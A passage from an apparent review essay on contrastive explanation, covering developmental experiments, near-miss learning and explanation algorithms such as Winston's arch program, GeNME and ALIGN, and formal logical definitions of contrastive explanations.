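| 5 to 6 | Yes | Gardens stayed in view | 26 | 3.41 |
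| 5 to 6 | Yes | Gardens shown one at a time, then removed | 25 | 1.16 |
| 5 to 6 | No | Gardens stayed in view | 26 | 2.15 |
| 4 | Yes | Gardens stayed in view | 28 | 1.29 |
| 4 | Yes | Experimenter asked what was alike | 29 | 3.00 |

Among the older children who had to explain, keeping the gardens in view changed the average score by 1.67 standard deviations (d = 1.67), a very large effect. Nearly all of the children in both groups remembered which gardens had sick carrots, so forgetting probably doesn't account for the difference. When asked for a final explanation, 18 of the 26 children who could see the gardens named soil as the only cause, compared with 4 of the 25 who couldn't.

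The 4-year-olds needed more help. Asking them what was alike about the two healthy gardens, and then about the two sick ones, raised their scores by a similarly large amount (d = 1.08). The experimenter had also placed the matching gardens side by side, so the improvement may not have come from the questions alone. The children's final explanations did not improve as clearly as their predictions. Of the 29 children who received this help, 14 named soil as the only cause, compared with 8 of the 28 who did not, but the difference was not significant.

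The older children who could compare but had not been asked to explain did no better than chance, and scored well below those who did both (d = 0.91). This suggests that seeing the gardens together is not enough, and that children must also be trying to explain something. The evidence is weaker than in the other two experiments, because Zheng and Gentner tested this group separately and compared it with a group from the first experiment. The children who only compared also did better than those who were asked to explain but could not compare (d = 0.64), so neither activity can replace the other.

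These results support Lombrozo's criterion more than they support systematicity. Soil colour is an attribute, and matching it across gardens doesn't require a system of relations. Shade and drought belong to a causal system that many of the children already knew about, since they said that plants need light and water. If connection to a known causal system had determined their answers, comparison should not have moved them from those causes to an isolated attribute that both sick gardens shared.

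The soil explanation was broader, but the children had no evidence that it was correct. The first four gardens fitted both explanations equally well, and a gardener might reasonably prefer two familiar causes to an unfamiliar effect of red soil. The experiments therefore show what leads children to prefer a broad explanation, but they don't show whether this preference helps children find the correct one.

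### When two patterns are equally broad

The foot rule and the antenna rule both sort all eight robots, so breadth cannot explain a preference for one over the other. In another experiment from 2013, which Edwards and colleagues describe, Williams and Lombrozo changed only the names of the two categories. Some people learned about "glorp" and "drent" robots, and others about "indoor" and "outdoor" ones. Explainers were more likely to find the antenna rule than the foot rule when the names were invented, but the reverse was true when the names were meaningful, presumably because a robot's feet matter more than its antennae for where it can walk. The names made no difference to people who studied the robots without explaining.

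Both rules cite alignable differences, so alignment cannot account for the change. A simple preference for relations over attributes cannot account for it either, because meaningful names made the relational rule, about which antenna is longer, less popular than the rule about the shape of the feet. Williams and Lombrozo still interpret the result as a preference for breadth, because a pattern that fits people's earlier beliefs seems more likely to hold for new cases. That interpretation makes "breadth" include much of what other psychologists would call causal knowledge.

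Younger children also seem to favour causal features when they explain. Legare and Lombrozo (2014) asked children to explain a toy in which gears turned a fan. According to Zheng and Gentner's summary, these children were better at repairing the toy and at building a new one than children who only watched it. The 3- and 4-year-olds among them were also worse at remembering the colours of the gears. The colours are easy to align, since every gear has one, but the children apparently paid less attention to them because colour had nothing to do with turning the fan.

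But being a cause cannot be the only criterion for what explains class membership. Edwards and colleagues give two possible answers to why a number is even, that it ends in a 2 and that it is divisible by 2. Neither is a cause. The last digit is an alignable difference between 12 and 13, and the rule about last digits covers every even number, just as divisibility does. Yet only divisibility is the reason 12 is even. The rule about digits is a useful test, but it depends on how people write numbers. In base three, for example, four is written as 11, which ends in an odd digit.

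Systematicity could favour divisibility here if someone's description connects it to other facts about numbers, such as the fact that 12 objects can be split into two equal groups. Gentner chose not to build a preference for causes into the theory, which helps in such cases. But the description has to include those connections, and a person who knows that they matter already knows a lot about why 12 is even.

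### Whether alignment can select an explanation

The best evidence that alignment itself directs people to explanatory differences is a 2001 study by Kurtz, Miao and Gentner, which Edwards and colleagues also summarise. College students read about two examples of heat flow that looked very different. Some of them analysed the two together and listed which parts corresponded. The differences they later listed between the examples were more relevant to the causes of heat flow than those listed by students who had not analysed the examples before. Systematicity predicts this result, since the common causal system should determine which differences stand out. However, the students who aligned the examples had also spent more time thinking about heat, which could have had the same effect.

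Even if the result holds, a difference can be attached to a connected system without being explanatory. Suppose a mechanic compares Lipton's smoking car with another of the same model that runs normally. The first has a clogged air filter and the second has a clean one, which is an alignable difference. The cars also have different radios, each with an aerial, an amplifier and speakers that affect one another. These parts form a connected causal system too, and a detailed description might make it deeper than the engine's. But the difference in radios doesn't explain the smoke, because only the filter is connected to it.

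The rule must therefore count a difference as a candidate only if matched relations connect it to whatever the question is about. This restriction excludes the radios and the colours of the gears but keeps the clogged filter and the diagonal brace. It also keeps the milk that Clover forgot, where the missing event has no counterpart. The restriction brings the rule close to a causal account for questions about events and to a definition for questions about numbers or shapes.

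A connection in a description can still be false, and alignment cannot detect this. Lavelle and colleagues say one should test an explanation by making the history of the fact like that of the foil in the relevant respect and seeing whether the outcome changes. In their example, Daisy's houseplant died, and her housekeeper admits that he didn't water it. But the plant also had botrytis, a fungal disease, and would have died even if he had watered it, so the lack of water doesn't explain its death. The Structure-Mapping Engine could return the missing water as a candidate explanation, but someone would need to experiment on plants, or know a lot about them, to reject it.

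A question may also have several good answers after this test. Lipton asks what an explanation should cite when there are several causal differences, especially if some favoured the foil. Systematicity can't settle this, because it doesn't measure how much a difference contributed to an outcome. The log-ratio weights don't measure this either, because they rank attributes only as evidence of class. Ranking the remaining differences requires further information, such as how much the outcome would have changed without each of them.

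Alignment is therefore more useful for proposing explanations than for selecting them. It can identify which parts to compare and describe a missing counterpart. It can also rule out differences unconnected to the outcome, but only if the description already contains the right connections. The evidence from robots, gears and gardens suggests that people choose among the remaining explanations by looking for patterns without exceptions and by using what they know about causes. In the tower experiment, Hoyos and Gentner made part of that choice for the children by building a pair that differed in little besides the brace.

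## Near misses as explanations of relational classes

A near miss is a non-member of a class that differs from a member in very few respects, like the unbraced tower that Hoyos and Gentner built to match the braced one. The term comes from computer science. In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, Winston (1970) used near misses to teach a program what an arch is.

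### Teaching a program what an arch is

Winston's program turned a scene of toy blocks into a network of objects and relations. *Vision and Description*, part of a 1971 report by Seymour Papert and Winston's supervisor Marvin Minsky, follows the program through four scenes:

| Scene | Label | What the program changed |
|---|---|---|
| A brick on two separate uprights | Arch | Stored the description |
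| The same, but the uprights touch | Not an arch | The uprights must not touch |
| The uprights don't support the top block | Not an arch | The uprights must support the top block |
| A wedge on two separate uprights | Arch | The top block can be any prism |

After the first scene, the program had a list of facts about one arch but no information about which ones an arch needs. The two near misses turned two of those facts into requirements. The wedge led the program to generalize its description to "prism", its smallest class containing both bricks and wedges. It learned "column" in a similar way. After a single four-block example, it allowed columns of any height, because "integer" was its smallest class containing both three and four.

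A near miss is useful to a learner because few differences could explain why it falls outside the class. If a non-arch differs from an arch in only one respect, that difference must be what disqualifies it, whereas if it differs in five, any of 31 combinations of those differences could be responsible.

However, what counts as one difference depends on the program's vocabulary. When the uprights touch, the opening between them also disappears, and a person might call that the real reason the structure isn't an arch. The program recorded the contact because it could recognise that relation. Minsky and Papert acknowledge that its final description doesn't explicitly contain the idea of a passage or hole. The program also needed priorities that ranked support and contact above colour, and a teacher who presented the scenes in a good order.

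Another way to choose an informative non-member, besides similarity, is to look for a counterexample to a wrong rule. *INDUCTION* (2026), a benchmark of logic problems, includes a task with "yes" and "no" worlds, each a small set of objects with known properties and relations. The solver has to write one formula that picks out exactly the target objects in every yes world but in none of the no worlds. The designers build the no worlds to rule out shortcut formulas that fit all the yes worlds. In Winston's sequence, "a block resting on two others" is a shortcut of this kind, and the scene with touching uprights rules it out.

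### From a learned rule to a near miss

Winston chose near misses so that a program could learn a rule. *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming* (Rabold, Siebers and Schmid, 2021) instead presents an algorithm, GeNME, that starts from a rule a program has already learned and searches for near misses that might help a person understand it. Gentner and Markman found that people list differences more easily for similar things, which gives some reason to expect this to work.

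The rules come from inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that derives logical rules from labelled examples and a set of known facts. In the main example, the facts describe the sex and the parents of people in a family of ten, and the program has learned this rule:

grandfather(A, B) if male(A), parent(A, C) and parent(C, B)

To explain why Ian is Kate's grandfather, GeNME takes the following steps:

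1. It finds the people who satisfy the rule in this case. Here A is Ian, C is Tom and B is Kate, so Ian is male, Ian is Tom's parent and Tom is Kate's parent.
2. It replaces a predicate in the rule with its opposite. Changing "male" to "female" gives a rule that fits grandmothers. Changing both occurrences of "parent" to "child" gives a rule that fits grandsons.
3. It lists every pair of people for whom the original rule fails. Ten people form 100 ordered pairs, counting each person paired with themselves. Four pairs consist of a grandfather and his grandchild, which leaves 96 candidates.
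4. It keeps the candidates that satisfy a changed rule.
5. It ranks them by degree, the number of variables that now stand for someone else.

Eight of the 96 candidates remain. The family tree shows who they are:

| A | C | B | Predicate changed | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jodie | Tom | Kate | male | 1 |
| Jodie | Tom | Mat | male | 2 |
| Lynn | Charlie | Kate | male | 2 |
| Lynn | Charlie | Mat | male | 3 |
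| Mat | Tom | Ian | parent | 2 |
| Mat | Tom | Jodie | parent | 2 |
| Mat | Charlie | Alan | parent | 3 |
| Mat | Charlie | Lynn | parent | 3 |

The nearest miss is Jodie, Kate's grandmother. Like Ian, she is a parent of Kate's parent Tom, so only the attribute "male" explains why Ian is Kate's grandfather and Jodie isn't. If the contrast is with Mat, Ian's grandson, that attribute doesn't help, because Mat is male too. The explanation is then the relation "parent", because Ian is a parent of Kate's parent, whereas Mat is a child of Ian's child. The foil can therefore determine whether the explanation is an attribute or a relation.

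The variables also determine which people correspond. Ian appears in the original case and the grandson case, but he is A in the first and B in the second, so he corresponds to Mat and not to himself. In Gentner and Markman's example from Kepler, the earth likewise has two different roles. The Structure-Mapping Engine has to find such a match by comparing whole descriptions, while GeNME gets it from the rule.

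Rabold and colleagues use pairs of opposites because plain negation is often too vague. In a world of small, medium and large blocks, "not large" could mean small or medium. Naming the opposite turns a missing property into an alignable difference, such as male against female. But someone has to supply the pairs and decide whether to change one occurrence or all of them, and GeNME can't produce a contrast that this person left out. Description logics, which are formal languages for defining classes, let a program derive some differences from the definitions.

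GeNME also chooses near misses only from the objects in its records, so every near miss is a real case. But if the family tree contained no grandmothers, the algorithm could not show that a grandfather has to be male.

A near-miss explanation can be no more accurate than the learned rule it is based on. In the arch example, the learned rule requires a wedge on top, because all the arches in the data had one. That rule would exclude the first arch Winston showed to his program. A near miss chosen with this rule would explain the rule faithfully, but the user would learn the same mistake from it.

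### Ranking the candidates

Changing one predicate doesn't always narrow the search much. Rabold and colleagues also applied GeNME to a program that identifies files a user could delete. Its rule counted a file as irrelevant if the same folder contained a newer file of the same type. They replaced "older" with "newer" and asked for near misses to two irrelevant files. In both cases, 68 of the 80 candidates satisfied the changed rule:

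| File | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| file10 | 1 | 19 | 48 |
| file112 | 1 | 8 | 59 |

A user would learn little from a list of 68 files, so the explanations are useful mainly because of the ranking. For each file, the ranking puts a single near miss first, a newer file of the same type in the same folder.

The arch example contains only three non-arches, and all three qualify as near misses. The nearest, with degree 1, is identical to the arch except that its uprights touch. The other two have degree 3. One has touching uprights and a brick on top. In the other, the block that is on top in the arch is underneath and supports the other two.

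Degree measures how many objects two cases share, not how similar they are. Jodie is a grandmother to both Kate and Mat, but the pair with Mat has degree 2, the same as the pair in which Mat is Ian's grandson. In the family example, the shared people are at least the same people. The arch with touching uprights, however, has degree 1 only because its description reuses the names of the blocks in the original arch. If every block in every structure had its own name, this non-arch would have degree 4 and the other two would have degree 5, although the pictures would look the same. The order would not change, but in a collection of photographs of unrelated objects, degree would be a poor guide to which object is closest.

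The search is also slow. With ten people and three variables, GeNME may have to check 999 alternative substitutions for each candidate and changed rule. Rabold and colleagues suggest considering only candidates already close to the original case, which would require a measure of similarity.

### What people thought of near misses

In an online study, Rabold and colleagues asked 73 adults to judge four types of explanation. For the family, participants imagined explaining "grandfather" to their friend Kate, whose culture defines family relations differently. They could give her a general rule, the example of Ian, the near miss of Jodie, or the far miss of Mat, Ian's grandson. For the arches, they imagined teaching a five-year-old with blocks.

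Participants first chose the more helpful explanation from each possible pair. The table shows each type's share of all choices:

| Topic | Rule | Example | Near miss | Far miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 43% | 37% | 17% | 3% |
| Arches | 30% | 45% | 18% | 8% |

Each type appeared in three of the six comparisons, so none could win more than 50% of them. For the family, the far miss lost almost every time, so most of the near miss's wins came from its comparison with the far miss. The near miss can have won only about one in eight of its comparisons with the rule and the example.

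Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how helpful each explanation was for three purposes:

| Topic | Purpose | Rule | Example | Near miss | Far miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Understanding the general concept | 4.97 | 4.52 | 2.93 | 2.19 |
| | Understanding a particular example | 4.14 | 4.70 | 2.49 | 2.37 |
| | Understanding what the concept excludes | 2.95 | 2.62 | 4.30 | 3.67 |
| Arches | Understanding the general concept | 4.45 | 4.70 | 2.70 | 2.36 |
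| | Understanding a particular example | 4.56 | 4.27 | 2.74 | 2.38 |
| | Understanding what the concept excludes | 3.25 | 2.73 | 3.95 | 3.82 |

Near misses got the highest ratings for showing what a concept excludes, but low ratings for the other two purposes. The low ratings for understanding a particular example may not count against contrastive explanation, even though it is supposed to explain why a particular object belongs to a class. Nobody had asked why Ian rather than Jodie was the grandfather, and the near miss described only Jodie, so participants had to work out the difference from Ian themselves. A sentence that mentioned both people and the difference between them might have been rated higher.

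The study offers weaker evidence that near misses are better than far ones. For the family, the near miss was about an attribute and the far miss was about a relation across three generations, so the far miss may have done worse because its sentence was harder to follow. For the arches, the two ratings for exclusion differ by only 0.13. When participants compared pairs of explanations for the arches, they preferred an example with a far miss to a rule with a near miss.

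For the arches, participants most often chose an example with a near miss (27% of the choices between pairs), slightly ahead of a rule with an example (25%). For the family, they most often chose a rule with an example (32%), followed by a rule with a near miss (21%). Near misses therefore seem more useful as a supplement than on their own. All these figures measure opinions about helpfulness. Rabold and colleagues did not test whether seeing a near miss made people better at recognising grandfathers or arches.

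### Finding near misses by alignment

The Structure-Mapping Engine can supply the measure of similarity that GeNME lacks. *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses* (McLure, Friedman and Forbus, 2015) uses the engine in ALIGN, a program that learns classes from labelled examples and finds its own near misses. Their earlier paper, *Learning concepts from sketches via analogical generalization and near-misses* (2010), addresses the same problem. Winston's program needed a teacher who knew how it represented a concept and who told it which examples were near misses. It also kept only one description per concept, so it could not learn a class whose members come in several forms.

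When ALIGN receives a new example, such as a sketch of an arch, it retrieves up to three similar examples from memory. It first makes a rough selection by counting the predicates each stored example shares with the new one, and then aligns the most promising candidates with the new example. The engine's similarity score is scaled from 0 to 1. If the score is above a threshold and the two examples have different labels, the pair is a near miss.

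ALIGN then uses the engine's candidate inferences. If an arch resembles a structure whose uprights touch, carrying the contact over to the arch gives the false inference that the arch's uprights touch. ALIGN therefore adopts contact as a condition that excludes a structure from the class. Inferences from the arch to the other structure give conditions for inclusion. If a part of the arch is a block and the corresponding part of the other structure isn't, ALIGN adds a tentative condition that an arch must have a block there.

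ALIGN can use a false inference to identify the difference that matters between classes, as in the earlier explanation of Lewis's trip to Monash. It can also handle a part with no counterpart. If the non-arch has an extra block touching one of the uprights, the program can form the condition that nothing else may touch that upright.

Many of these conditions are irrelevant to the class, and ALIGN finds those by aligning the arch with other arches. It drops a condition for inclusion if any arch in the group fails it, and a condition for exclusion if any arch in the group meets it. The program can keep several groups for one class, each with its own conditions. To classify a new object, it retrieves a similar example and accepts that example's label unless one of the conditions rules it out.

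In the first of two experiments, the program had to classify 44 sketches. Of these, 28 belonged to six classes, including arches, bridges and triangles, and the other 16 were imitations, such as false arches, that belonged to no class. Without near misses, the program was right 55% of the time, compared with 21% for guessing. Adding near misses improved its performance by 7% (p < 0.01). The second experiment used 60 regions on maps from a strategy game, ten each of isthmuses, peninsulas, straits, bays, archipelagos and islands. Accuracy peaked at 77% with near misses and 62% without (p < 0.05).

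The second comparison may overstate how well both versions perform, since McLure and colleagues tried a range of similarity thresholds and reported the best result for each version. The results do show that the similarity of the compared examples matters. With a low threshold, ALIGN compared examples that were less alike and produced many conditions, most of them incidental. With a high threshold, its groups were so small that it had few other examples to help it remove bad conditions.

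The gains in accuracy show that the differences helped to tell the classes apart, but nobody asked people whether those differences made good explanations. GeNME takes its differences from the rule that produced the program's decision, so they are certain to matter to that decision. ALIGN needs no rule or list of opposites, but it can produce an incidental difference that no later example has yet ruled out.

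### Pain, disgust and the missing relations

Near misses are harder to find in images and videos because a program must first recognise the objects and relations. *Explaining with Attribute-based and Relational Near Misses* (Finzel, Kuhn and colleagues, 2023) avoided this step by using videos of faces in which experts had already labelled the muscle movements. Pain and disgust look similar, and doctors may have to tell them apart in patients who can't speak. One set of learned rules used attributes, such as which movements occurred, and another used relations in time, such as whether lowering the brows overlapped with closing the eyes.

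To explain why a sequence showed pain, the researchers found the most similar disgust sequence and listed the differences. They measured similarity in two ways. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared features by the number of features that appear in either sequence. The overlap coefficient divides it by the number of features in whichever sequence has fewer. The table gives the average number of differences in an explanation:

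| Features compared | Similarity measure | Near miss | Far miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes used by the rules | Jaccard | 4.52 | 6.72 |
| | Overlap | 4.65 | 6.21 |
| All attributes | Jaccard | 7.92 | 18.92 |
| | Overlap | 8.69 | 12.33 |
| All relations | Jaccard | 50.68 | 99.88 |
| | Overlap | 69.76 | 57.49 |

Finzel and colleagues conclude that near misses give shorter explanations, but this nearly follows from the definition, since similar sequences have few differences to list. The last row is an exception, probably because the overlap coefficient does not count the longer sequence's extra relations. If a sequence with five relations shares all of them with a sequence that has 100, the two get a perfect score of 1 despite 95 differences, while their Jaccard index is only 0.05.

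When the researchers compared only the relations that the rules used, they found no near misses, because the rules for pain and the rules for disgust had no relation in common. They take this as a sign that timing separates the two expressions. That may be true of pain, but the relational rules for disgust covered only 42 sequences, compared with 93 for the attribute rules. More generally, a near miss needs shared structure as well as a difference, and rules that keep only what distinguishes each class may discard the shared structure. Comparing the full descriptions restores it, but the explanations then contain 50 or more items.

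### Near misses for image classifiers

Neural networks that classify photographs have no written rules or labelled relations. In *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification*, Schmid, Finzel and Kaidashova (2025) instead measured similarity with the network's internal representation of each image, as Finzel, Knoblach and Thaler (2024) had suggested. They trained a network to distinguish teapots from vases. To explain why the network classified an image as a teapot, their program finds the vase with the most similar representation. It then estimates how much each of 512 internal units, which it treats as concepts, contributed to the classification of each image. It uses these estimates to list concepts for each image, removes those on both lists and reports the rest. The explanation is that the image is a teapot because it contains certain concepts and lacks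 others.

These explanations can be long. Schmid and colleagues ranked the concepts by their contribution and divided them into four ranges, each accounting for a quarter of the total. The median explanation had about 17 concepts in the strongest range, and about 40, 78 and 100 in the others. They conclude that relevant concepts give simpler explanations. At least part of this result comes from how they defined the ranges, because it takes more weak concepts than strong ones to make up a quarter of the total.

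Adding visual noise to the images significantly changed the length of the explanations in all four ranges. The direction of the change is unclear because the results section reports shorter explanations and the discussion describes longer ones. Turning the images upside down had little effect. Schmid and colleagues measured only how many concepts an explanation contained, so an explanation's content could have changed completely without affecting this measure.

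The method also leaves out relations. The presence of a spout can be enough to distinguish a teapot from a vase. But if both objects have a handle, the program removes "handle" from the explanation, even if the handles are in different places. Aligning the two objects would match their handles and could then show the difference in position. For a class like "arch", where the same three blocks can form a member or a non-member, a list of concepts may not show any difference between the two.

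*Explainable AI Approach using Near Misses Analysis* (2024) uses the term "near misses" differently, to mean the labels that a network considers most probable for an image. These labels indicate which classes the network tends to confuse, so they might suggest a foil, but they don't provide a second object to compare with the first.

A program that learned relational rules from images could give GeNME the starting point it needs. *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (2026) describes a system that learns such rules about pictures of handwritten digits without being told which digit each shows. In its tests on relational data, however, the system received the relations between the pictures as text and did not have to extract them from the images.

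Models that match images with captions still have difficulty recognizing relations, even when they are trained on near misses. *Discarded or Unreachable?*, published in November 2026, tested this with nearly ideal near misses. The study paired an image with its mirror image and changed only the word for the spatial relation in the caption. The trained models chose correctly among four options between 22% and 27% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Models trained with a mirrored counterpart for every example did no better than models trained with none.

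The training set had only 65,536 samples, so more data might help. A separate test of the same models recovered some information about position, with scores of 32% to 37%, while publicly available models scored 81% to 99%. A model can therefore contain information about position without using it when scoring how well an image and a caption match. If the representations used to select near misses have the same weakness, a program could pick an image that looks very similar without detecting the relation that makes it a non-member.

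## Formal definitions of what is shared and what differs

In the study by Rabold and colleagues, participants saw a near miss by itself and had to work out how it differed from the original case. Other researchers have defined explanations that state how two cases differ, and sometimes also what they share, precisely enough for a program to compute them.

### Causes that come in pairs

Miller's 2021 article *Contrastive Explanation* turns Lipton's difference condition into a formal definition. It uses a structural causal model, a set of variables with a function that computes each variable from others. In the model of the arthropod program, the type of animal determines the five attributes in the table, and the attributes determine the output. The program outputs "unknown" for any combination of attributes that isn't in the table.

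Miller uses Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of an actual cause. Roughly, a set of values is an actual cause of an outcome if both occurred, if different values would have prevented the outcome while certain other variables stayed as they were, and if no smaller part of the set meets these conditions. A bee's six legs are an actual cause of the output "bee", because the program would not output "bee" for an animal with any other number of legs. Each of the other four attributes is also an actual cause.

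For an alternative question, such as why the program output "bee" rather than "fly", a contrastive cause pairs two values of the same variable or variables. One value must be at least part of an actual cause of the fact ("bee"), and the other must be at least part of a cause of the foil ("fly") in some hypothetical setting of the model. The values must differ, which excludes the number of legs because both insects have six. The remaining pairs are a stinger versus no stinger and four wings versus two.

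Either pair answers the question, and someone could give the answer about wings without knowing anything else about the animal. But changing only the wings would make the program output "unknown" instead of "fly", because no animal in the table has two wings and a stinger. Miller proves that changing all the pairs together, as far as they are consistent, produces the foil.

A congruent question compares two images, one that the program labelled a bee and one it labelled a fly. The definition is simpler because both outputs occurred, so it needs no hypothetical setting. The answer consists of the same two pairs. Miller also allows the two cases to come from different models. For example, if an updated program gives an old image a new label, the explanation can cite the changed function.

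Miller counts a contrastive cause as an explanation only if it gives the questioner new information. Oddly, this leaves nothing to explain in the bee example to someone who knows the table and the output, because they can already infer that the animal has four wings. Miller accepts the same conclusion in an example about planning, and offers a more general definition for people who don't know how the program works.

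These pairs leave out everything that the fact and the foil share, but the change would work partly because of those shared attributes. Removing a bee's stinger and two of its wings gives a fly only because the bee already has six legs, five eyes and compound eyes.

### A formula for the common ground

Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, give the shared content its own place. They work mainly in propositional logic, where a description consists of true-or-false statements joined by "and", "or" and "not". Under their definition, an explanation of why one object belongs to class P and another to class Q consists of three formulas, A, B and C, such that

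description of the fact ⇒ (A and C) ⇒ (P and not Q)

description of the foil ⇒ (B and C) ⇒ (Q and not P)

where ⇒ means "implies". A and B contain the difference, and C contains the common ground. The formulas must have the smallest possible total size, counting each occurrence of a basic statement. If there is a tie, the explanation with the longest C wins.

A statement that appears in both A and B counts twice, so moving it to C reduces the total. Suppose class P contains objects with exactly two of the properties p, q and r, and class Q contains objects with exactly one. The fact has p and q, and the foil has only p. Separate explanations would need all three properties of each object, or six statements. The combined explanation needs four, because it states only once that both objects have p and lack r, and then adds that the fact has q and the foil does not.

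Geibinger and colleagues also explain why the common ground can matter even though it doesn't distinguish the two classes. Neither cats nor dogs can fly, so being unable to fly can't explain why one animal is a cat and another is a dog. But an explanation may need to include it to rule out a crow.

If there is only one object, B and C have to describe an imagined foil. Geibinger and colleagues define two versions of the problem, in which the goal is to find either the shortest reasons or the smallest change to the object. They compare the two using a program that classifies seabirds. It classifies a bird as a pelican if it has a pouch under its beak, and as a seagull if it has no pouch, is small, and has either a grey wing or both a white body and webbed feet. The example bird is large and has a pouch, a white body and webbed feet, but no grey wing.

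The smallest-change version sensibly answers that the bird would be a seagull if it had no pouch and were small. The shortest-reasons version also requires a grey wing, although the bird's white body and webbed feet would be enough without it. The grey wing adds one statement to B, for a total of four, while the body and feet would add two to C, for a total of five. Minimising the total can therefore leave out shared features.

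The smallest-change version can also put part of the difference into C. In the seabird example, C includes the statement that the bird is not both pouched and small. This is true of both the pelican and the imagined seagull, but a person would hardly list it as a similarity. Combined with "pouched" in A, it implies that the pelican is large, and combined with "small" in B, it implies that the seagull has no pouch. In their case studies of single objects, Geibinger and colleagues allowed only plain lists of properties, which excludes such statements.

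One case study explains why a decision tree classified an iris as versicolor rather than virginica. According to the formulas, the petals are between 2.45 and 4.75 cm long for both species, but at most 1.65 cm wide for versicolor and wider for virginica. The article's commentary says longer petals would have changed the species, but the formulas don't support this.

These explanations are hard to compute. Most versions of the problem are complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP, and even checking a proposed explanation can require considering every combination of properties.

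### One pattern filled in twice

Both definitions so far compare the values of the same variable, such as the number of wings, so nobody has to work out what corresponds to what. Koopmann, Mahmood and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Tell the Difference?*, consider cases where the fact and the foil are related to different things. They use description logic, in which a knowledge base contains rules about classes and facts about individuals. Their example has three rules:

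- A qualified person who has published in a journal gets an interview.
- A person who leads a group or has funding is qualified.
- A postdoc cannot lead a group.

Alice published in the journal AIJ, leads the KR group, and has NSF funding. Bob is a postdoc who published at AAAI, which the knowledge base does not list as a journal. The rules imply that Alice gets an interview, but not that Bob does.

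Separate explanations of the two results can both be correct but rely on different ways of being qualified. For example, Alice gets an interview because she published in a journal and leads a group, while Bob would have got one if AAAI were a journal and he had funding. A reader who puts these explanations together can't tell whether Bob needed a group, funding or both, or that Alice has funding too.

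Koopmann and colleagues instead use one pattern with variables and fill it in once for each person:

| Pattern | Filled in for Alice | Filled in for Bob | Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| x published at y | Alice published at AIJ | Bob published at AAAI | Common |
| y is a journal | AIJ is a journal | AAAI is a journal (missing) | Difference |
| x has funding from z | Alice has funding from the NSF | Bob has funding from someone (missing) | Difference |

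In words, both have published, but only Alice's publication is in a journal, and only she has funding.

The pattern and the rules together must imply that both people get an interview. Every statement must be true of Alice, and none may be superfluous. The common part must also be true of Bob. If the statements missing for Bob would contradict the knowledge base, the explanation must include a minimal set of facts to give up.

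"Missing" means only that the statement does not follow from the knowledge base. Description logics do not assume that unrecorded facts are false, so Bob may have funding that nobody entered. In that case, the explanation accounts for the program's conclusion about Bob but not for his actual situation.

### Three ways to choose the best explanation

The same question can have many such explanations. Koopmann and colleagues propose choosing the one with the smallest difference, the fewest conflicts or the largest common part. These criteria can disagree, as they do when the explanation about funding competes with one about leading a group:

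| | Explanation by funding | Explanation by leading a group |
|---|---|---|
| Common part | x published at y | x published at y; z is a group |
| Difference | y is a journal; x has funding from z | y is a journal; x leads z |
| Filled in for Bob | Bob, AAAI, an unnamed funder | Bob, AAAI, KR |
| Conflict | None | Bob is a postdoc |

Neither difference can be made smaller. The funding explanation has fewer conflicts, and the group explanation has one more common statement, that KR is a group. But that statement isn't about Bob. It counts as shared because KR takes the place of z for both people.

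The common part is more useful for excluding empty answers. The definition allows "Alice got an interview and Bob didn't" as an explanation, which has a very small difference and no conflicts. Only the preference for a large common part counts against it.

Another way to exclude it is to allow only explicitly recorded facts, but this can hide what two people share. Suppose that all professors are qualified and that qualified nominees get job offers. The knowledge base records that Alice is a professor and a nominee, and that Bob is qualified. Using only recorded facts, the explanation for why Alice gets an offer and Bob doesn't is that Alice is a professor and a nominee and Bob is neither. If inferred facts are also allowed, the explanation is that both are qualified but only Alice is a nominee. This is better because Bob didn't need to be a professor to get an offer.

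Koopmann and colleagues also calculated how hard it is to verify that an explanation is the best. Their results for a lightweight description logic and for a more expressive one that includes negation are as follows:

| Criterion | Lightweight logic | More expressive logic |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation's difference is a proper part of this one | Polynomial time | ExpTime-complete |
| Fewest statements in the difference | coNP-complete | ExpTime-complete |
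| Fewest conflicts, new individuals allowed | ExpTime-complete | coNExpTime-complete |
| Fewest conflicts, no new individuals | coNP-complete | ExpTime-complete |
| Most statements in the common part | coNP-complete | ExpTime-complete |

Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for coNP-complete problems, and provably none exists for ExpTime-complete ones. Avoiding conflicts is especially computationally hard because it may require inventing individuals, like Bob's unnamed funder, and in the worst case their number grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

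The researchers built a prototype for the easiest criterion, in the first row. In its basic form, the method starts with a variable for every possible pairing of individuals, so the six individuals in the interview example need 36 variables. It lists the statements that hold for both members of a pairing or only for the fact's member, and then removes statements until no smaller difference is possible.

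Koopmann and colleagues tested the prototype on randomly generated questions about 14 lightweight and 67 more expressive knowledge bases. It answered about 35 of 50 questions per knowledge base within a ten-minute limit. The explanations averaged 1.42 statements in the difference and 0.45 in the common part for the lightweight knowledge bases, and 1.29 and 0.34 for the others, so most explanations probably had no common part. Koopmann and colleagues attribute the short explanations to simple data, but nothing in the prototype favored a larger common part either. They did not test the explanations on people.

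### Contrasting two classes for one individual

The question in the interview example is congruent, meaning that it is about two people and one class. *Rethinking Explanations* (Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) also covers alternative questions, which are about one person and two classes. In its example, a company hires qualified AI experts. Publishing or working in an AI topic makes someone an AI expert, and publishing in a theoretical topic makes someone a theorist. Alice and Bob are both qualified, but Alice publishes in machine learning and Bob in mathematics.

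To explain why the company hired Alice rather than Bob, their method takes a minimal set of rules and facts that implies Alice was hired (the fact), and another that would imply Bob was hired (the foil) if certain missing statements were true. It then removes the statements the two sets share. Two statements count as shared if replacing "Alice" with "Bob" makes them identical, so "Alice is qualified" and "Bob is qualified" are removed. The remaining difference is that Alice publishes in machine learning and Bob does not. Unlike Koopmann and colleagues, they use the shared statements to shorten the explanation but leave them out of the answer.

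Mahmood and colleagues prefer explanations in which the reasons for the fact and the foil are as alike as possible. Bob could also have become an AI expert by working in machine learning. An explanation based on this would leave four unmatched statements, including two different rules, whereas the one based on publishing leaves none. This preference avoids the mismatch between leading a group and having funding. However, it can favour a very long explanation over one with four statements if every statement about the fact in the longer one has a counterpart about the foil.

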